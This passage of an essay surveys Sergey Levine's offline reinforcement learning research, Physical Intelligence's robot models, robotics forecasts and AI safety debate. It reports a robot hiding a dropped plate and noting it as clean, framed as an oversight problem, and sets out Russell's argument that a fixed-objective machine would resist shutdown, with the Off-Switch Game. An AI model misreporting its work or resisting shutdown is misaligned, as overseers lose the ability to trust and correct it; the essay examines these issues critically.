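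With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the algorithm can't list the actions in the data. BEAR instead compares a few of the policy's actions with a few recorded ones, using a statistical measure of distance between samples. With so few samples, the measure depends mostly on whether the two sets cover the same region and little on how often each action occurs. BEAR also trains several Q-functions and improves the policy using the lowest of their estimates.

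In simulated movement tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that BEAR was the only method they tested that learned well from both random and near-optimal data. Ordinary reinforcement learning often did well on the random data, which supports their diagnosis, because a random policy tries everything and so leaves no action unfamiliar. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs, and they had no reliable rule for when to stop.

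### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach, also with Levine as a coauthor. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions, so that the policy has no reason to choose them. For each state in the data, it adds a penalty to the usual training error:

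α × [log(sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions].

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the largest Q-value when that value is much larger than the others. With estimates of 5, 4 and 9, it comes to 9.02. If the two recorded actions are equally common, their estimates average 4.5, and the penalty is 4.52 × α. Lowering the false estimate from 9 to 2 cuts the penalty to 0.85 × α. Training therefore pushes the 9 down and the two recorded values up, while the usual training error keeps the recorded values close to what the data support.

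Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Individual recorded actions may still be valued too highly. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in each recorded state, so it doesn't strictly cover the example above.

CQL added about 20 lines of code to Soft Actor-Critic. In one benchmark, AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal by combining parts of different recorded runs. On a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2 and all five other methods, including BEAR and plain imitation, scored 0. On the large mazes, CQL scored only about 15, and the others again scored 0.

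Too strong a penalty also makes good actions look bad. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this excess pessimism by using the rewards from several recorded steps in each update, whereas CQL uses the reward from only one. Their method consistently outperformed single-step methods on the same family of benchmarks, so how much caution to apply is still an active question.

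In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), Levine and his colleagues also used CQL's penalty to make exploration safer. They reversed its sign so that a second Q-function overestimates the probability of a catastrophic failure. Before each move, the agent samples actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none of 100 samples qualifies, it takes the least risky one. In five simulated robot tasks, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. It can't eliminate failures, because the agent needs to fail a few times to learn what failure is.

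### When imitation is good enough

*Behavioural cloning* trains a network to copy the recorded actions. It needs no reward or Q-function, so it has no false estimates to spread. In CQL's own results, cloning slightly outscored CQL, 107.0 to 104.8, on an expert's recordings of the two-legged runner. When the researchers mixed in random behaviour, cloning fell to 1.3 while CQL scored 92.5.

Several groups had reported that cloning did better even on some imperfect data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, with Levine as a coauthor, tried to work out when each method should win. They compared upper bounds on how far each falls short of the best possible return, which they scaled to be at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

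cloning: (C − 1) × H ÷ 2 + S × H ÷ N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C × S × H ÷ N) + C × S × H ÷ N,

where S is the number of states, H the length of the task and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour. It equals 1 if the data come from that policy and rises as they leave more of its behaviour out.

For a 100-step task with 100 states and a million recorded steps, the bound with perfect data (C = 1) is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If C rises to 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.51, while the offline bound stays at 0.11. More data of the same quality would lower the offline bound, but cloning's bound would never fall below 0.5, because cloning copies the flaws in the data.

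These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict scores on particular tasks. They do suggest that "expert data" can be less adequate than it sounds, since people make mistakes and even a perfect expert's recordings fall short if the robot later starts from a different position. Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning has an advantage over cloning when a reward comes only on success, when only a few states require exactly the right action, or when the task is long and the data are noisy. It has no advantage if the data come from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the environment.

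Their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games broadly agreed with this, and on long tasks offline reinforcement learning from noisy data could even beat cloning from expert data. But these results took careful tuning, and they left open how best to do it. Checking the finished policy is harder still, because, as Rahtz and colleagues pointed out, without a simulator the only way to estimate how safe an offline-trained agent is may be to run it and risk an accident.

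## 2021 to 2026: robot foundation models and Levine's public views on AI

From 2021 onwards, Levine also wrote essays about what kind of data could give an AI system a general understanding of the physical world. In *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021), he argued that machine learning works best with large models and large, varied datasets, and that the need for human labelling limits how much data anyone can use. He proposed using offline reinforcement learning to train a program on recorded data, with goals that need no labels, such as reaching any state that appears in the data. To reach many different states, the program has to learn how its actions change the world.

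### The arm farm and prior knowledge

At Google, Levine had already tried an extreme form of learning by acting. He and his colleagues filled a conference room with robot arms, which they called the arm farm, and had them practise grasping objects, starting with no knowledge. In a 2026 interview on the Peterman Pod, a technology podcast, Levine recalled that the arms learned to grasp, but that the skill was a poor starting point for anything harder. "Now I can pick up anything, but so what?" he said. He had assumed that robots should perhaps learn from scratch because people do. He had also doubted that language would help, because monkeys handle objects well without it.

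Levine now thinks a robot starting from nothing faces a harder problem than any person or animal does. Someone assembling flat-pack furniture, for example, has seen furniture before and knows what the result should look like. He would advise his younger self to take prior knowledge more seriously, though he still favours learning from experience. But in a 2023 interview with Imbue, an AI company, he defended experiments in which robots start from nothing, because researchers learn a lot by testing how extreme a design can be and still work.

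### What language models learn from text

Language models are the most obvious source of prior knowledge. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine asked why predicting the next word of a text has produced such capable systems, while predicting video has not. He suggested that a language model can copy some of what the mind produces, because people have already learned about the world and recorded the results in writing. He called this copying "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If his explanation is right, the model's simple training method need not resemble the way the mind learns. The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall.

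He gave a simpler explanation in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model trained to predict all of it could use all its capacity on the clouds and never learn to predict the people. Text leaves out most of what people don't care about. This would explain the gap between text and video even if language models copy nothing about how the mind works, so the poor results from video don't show which explanation is right.

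Levine expects robots to have an advantage over video models because a robot has a job to do, which determines what is worth noticing. He compared a video model to someone who watches a year of assorted sport and is only then told to play tennis. Someone who knew about the tennis from the start would learn much more from the same recordings.

Language models have since proved more useful for physical tasks than the essay might suggest. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang (2026) reported that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra were starting to perform robot tasks quite competently. This is compatible with Levine's argument, because a model can be good at applying what people already know without being able to discover new facts about the physical world.

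### The dispute over substitute data

In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine called data that stand in for real robot experience "sporks", after the utensil that combines a spoon and a fork and does neither job very well. These data include simulations, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers that a person uses in place of a robot's hand.

Levine argued that substitute data can become less useful as models improve. Suppose a company trains a kitchen robot on videos of people washing dishes. The videos help only where the person's movements would also work for the robot and the model treats the two situations as alike. A more capable model is better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper, so it can learn one behaviour for the videos and another for the robot. Developers can hide the difference, for instance by editing out the hands, but this also removes information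 the model could have used. Levine therefore recommended supplementing robot data with substitute data, but opposed using substitute data as a replacement.

One reader objected in the comments that real-world data are obviously the best for training and that the useful question is how much a robot needs, since tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before they play real opponents. Another reader pointed out that a simple two-fingered gripper may differ more from a robot with dexterous hands than a human does, in which case human video could be a better source of training data for that robot than gripper data, even by Levine's standard.

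Jang makes the strongest case for substitutes. He used to believe that home robots would require millions of hours of recordings from robots that people operated remotely in customers' homes. He changed his mind after several companies, including Nvidia and Sunday Robotics, trained models mainly on other data and added a small amount from the target robot at the end. By his estimate, a typical training collection in 2026 contains:

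- millions of hours of video filmed from a person's point of view
- hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers
- tens of thousands of hours from remotely operated robots
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the specific robot.

There is thus roughly a hundred times as much human video as robot data. But tens of thousands of hours of robot data is still a lot, so these collections don't show that a developer could do without it.

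Levine's reply is that robot experience should come first, because it gives a model the physical understanding it needs to make use of everything else. He drew this conclusion from an experiment he described on the Peterman Pod, in which his colleague Suraj Nair and a collaborator at Georgia Tech added human video to a model they had already trained on robots. They compared the model's internal representations of human and robot behaviour. The two were completely separate when the model had little robot data, but with a lot of data from many different robots, the representations grouped by task, whether a person or a robot was doing it.

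This result supports training on robots first, but it fits poorly with *Sporks of AGI*, where Levine expected a better model to separate human and robot data more sharply. The better-trained model instead represented them more similarly. Similar representations don't prove that a robot will succeed at a task it has seen only people do.

Simulation has worked better for walking and flying robots than for robots that handle objects, because handling depends on small changes in friction, contact and shape that are hard to measure and even harder to simulate. One commenter on Levine's essay argued that simulators may improve faster than models do, until a model can't tell their images from real ones, but a simulated plate can look perfect and still slide wrongly. Levine argued in Patel's interview that practice in a simulator can help a system rehearse what it knows but can't give it new facts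 about the world. Investment in simulation continues. In July 2026, World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, announced that it had bought the simulation company SceniX, as Li, Li and Casado (2026) discussed in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*.

### How Physical Intelligence's models work

Physical Intelligence builds *robot foundation models*, large models trained on data from many robots and tasks and meant to be adapted to new ones. Levine told Patel that the company starts with an existing vision-language model, a language model that can also take in images, and adds an "action expert", a part of the network that produces movements. For its first model, π0, the company started with Google's openly available Gemma.

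Given camera images and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", the model can first generate intermediate steps in words, such as picking up a dish and then the sponge. The action expert then produces motor commands. Because a joint can move by any amount, whereas words come from a fixed vocabulary, the action expert uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement. This lets the model produce one of several good movements. A network trained to predict the average demonstration might steer straight into a glass if half the demonstrators had reached round it to the left and half to the right.

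The same model can control different robots because it always outputs the same number of values, and a robot with fewer joints doesn't use the extra ones. The model still usually needs some data from each robot it will run on.

In an experiment that Levine described in 2026, the company reduced this requirement by having a model generate an image of the next stage of a task before choosing its actions. A UR5, a common industrial arm, folded a T-shirt this way even though the training data had no examples of a UR5 doing so. The arm's joints have to move differently from those of other robots, but a half-folded shirt looks much the same whichever robot is holding it.

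In another experiment, which tested memory, a robot washed plates and kept written notes on which ones it had finished. It dropped the grey plate on the floor, drove its base over it so that it was out of sight, and noted that the grey plate was clean. Levine told the story as an example of a childlike mistake. It is also a problem for oversight, since a supervisor who read only the notes would have believed the plate was clean.

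### Reinforcement learning in π∗0.6

Most robot learning still relied on demonstrations in 2026, according to the abstract of *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a talk Levine gave at the ICLR conference. Copying demonstrations gives a robot a starting point, but he doubts it can provide the last few percentage points of reliability. He told Patel that robots should be trained in the same order as language models, which first learn to predict text and then improve through reinforcement learning.

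Physical Intelligence applied this sequence in π∗0.6, which it released in November 2025. The robot attempts a task, and an operator can take over to correct it, much as in HIL-SERL. A second network learns from the recorded attempts to predict how many steps remain before the task succeeds. If it predicts 100 steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80 instead of 90, the robot is ten steps ahead, so the actions in between count as good. If it instead predicts 120, the robot is 30 steps behind, and those actions count as bad.

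The company attaches this verdict to each recorded action as short text and trains the model on all the actions, good and bad. When the robot is working, its instructions specify good actions. The model therefore learns from its failures without being trained to repeat them. The method also avoids the main problem of offline Q-learning, because training never requires a network to estimate the value of an action that nobody tried. On some of the hardest tasks, the company's researchers found that the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

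In one test, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. It spilled coffee grounds a few times and wiped them up with a cloth. But Levine said on the Peterman Pod that a person chose what it should do next, including when to clean the machine, and updated the instruction about every five minutes. The test is good evidence that the robot could carry out short tasks repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that it could run a coffee bar. Levine said the company was working on a model to give these instructions automatically.

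π∗0.6 also assembled boxes for several days at a San Francisco chocolate factory that needed them.

### Forecasts for useful robots

In September 2025, Patel asked Levine when a robot would be able to run a household entirely by itself. Levine first said it would take less than ten years. When Patel pressed him for a median, he said, "I think five is a good median," or about 2030. He hoped that within one or two years a robot would be in use doing something people actually wanted done.

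In the 2026 interview, he said that robots in structured settings could start "now or next year", and that less structured settings such as homes might take a few more years, though probably not a decade. His earlier forecast for homes was for a robot that needs no help, while this one was for robots useful enough to start working there and learning from the experience. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore not evidence that he had become more or less optimistic.

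Levine cares most about when this learning begins, because he expects a feedback loop in which robots at work collect data that make them more useful. The data have to be varied, so a robot that welds the same car part a million times won't contribute much. Homes provide more variety than factories, but robots there must be more competent and safer from the outset.

Falling robot prices also help. Levine said the PR2 he used in 2014 cost $400,000, the arms he bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000 each, and the arms at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000 each.

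Self-driving cars took far longer to arrive than their early demonstrations suggested, but Levine gave several reasons why robots might be quicker. Systems for interpreting images are much better than they were in 2009, when Google began its driving project. Language models can make sensible guesses about unfamiliar situations, for example about what a "slippery floor" sign implies. Above all, many household mistakes do little harm, which is why most parents would let a child try washing the dishes alone but not driving.

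Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, gave reasons for caution in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* (2025). He was discussing AI agents and cars, but his argument also applies to robots. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy said that each further nine takes as much work as the last, and estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his about five years there.

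A household robot that does 100 tasks a day would fail ten times a day at 90% reliability, once a day at 99%, and once every ten days at 99.9%. At Tesla's pace, getting from 90% to 99.9% would take roughly three to five years, which just fits Levine's forecast. Reaching 99.99% would take about two more years, probably too long for the forecast. There is no particular reason to expect robots to improve at Tesla's pace, but the timing depends heavily on how many failures people will tolerate. Levine named reliability as the most likely reason for his forecast to fail. A person can rephrase a question to a chatbot until the answer is good enough, but a robot that needs such attention for every task saves little work.

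Jang's forecast is similar to Levine's. In April 2026 Jang predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, and that they would interest a few thousand enthusiasts but not replace anyone's labour.

Levine also has a financial reason to be optimistic, because the valuation that Physical Intelligence has been negotiating makes sense only if useful robots arrive fairly soon. To his credit, he has repeatedly warned that impressive demonstrations, including his company's, are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in an unfamiliar home.

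On jobs, he told both interviewers that people shouldn't think of robots as mechanical people. He compared them to bulldozers, and expects them to make workers more productive, as coding assistants have done for programmers. He recommended education as the best protection against disruption. Patel objected that the skills people learn through education might be the easiest to automate, and Levine answered that the main benefit of education is the ability to learn new skills.

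### Levine and Stuart Russell on AI safety

The Peterman Pod host asked Levine how he would deal with safety concerns that a very capable robot model might raise. Levine said AI safety was not a new subject and credited Stuart Russell, a Berkeley colleague, with discussing it more than a decade earlier. But he thought the important problems also depend on how society reacts and which tools people adopt, and that these are very hard to foresee. His company's approach is to put systems into use, watch what goes right and wrong, and adjust. He expected AI that can act in the physical world to raise more concerns than AI confined to computers, and admitted he had no great answer.

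This is consistent with his 2017 grant proposal with Dragan, although they planned to look for the same faults more systematically than by watching a product in use. They would have deliberately given robots flawed objectives under controlled conditions.

Russell wants researchers to solve the problem of fixed objectives first. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that building machines to pursue a fixed objective is a mistake, because people can't specify everything they care about. A sufficiently capable machine with the wrong objective would also tend to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't achieve the objective while off. Correcting the machine afterwards might then fail when it mattered most. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour, an idea closely related to inverse reinforcement learning.

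*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, shows why uncertainty could help. A robot about to throw away a pile of papers might estimate a 60% chance that the owner wants them gone, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, worth −10. Throwing them away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot lets the owner stop it, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to 6, so the robot does better by leaving the owner in control. A robot that was certain the owner wanted the papers gone would gain nothing by waiting. The result also assumes that the owner knows what is in the pile and decides correctly, which becomes less likely as decisions get more complicated.

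The two approaches can be combined, since a robot designed as Russell suggests would still need testing in real homes, but they differ on what must be in place before deployment. Levine's contrast between dishes and driving helps in judging this. Deploying a robot and then adjusting it works well when the likely mistake is a broken plate, because the damage is small, someone will notice it, and the robot can learn from it. The same policy would be reckless for a car, because its first mistake may kill somebody.

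Not all household tasks fall on the safe side of that line. The robot that hid the grey plate made a minor mistake, but one that might have gone unnoticed. Levine also described a test of π0.5, an earlier model, in which a robot couldn't open the cutlery drawer, so it put the utensils in the oven. A person watching could take them out, but in a home with nobody watching, the mistake might go unnoticed until someone turned the oven on.

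Levine told Patel that some manipulation tasks are safety-critical, and that for these a robot needs common sense, meaning the ability to predict a bad outcome without experiencing it first. The utensils in the oven are an example of common sense failing. He considers using common sense to recover from such mistakes one of the steps still ahead.
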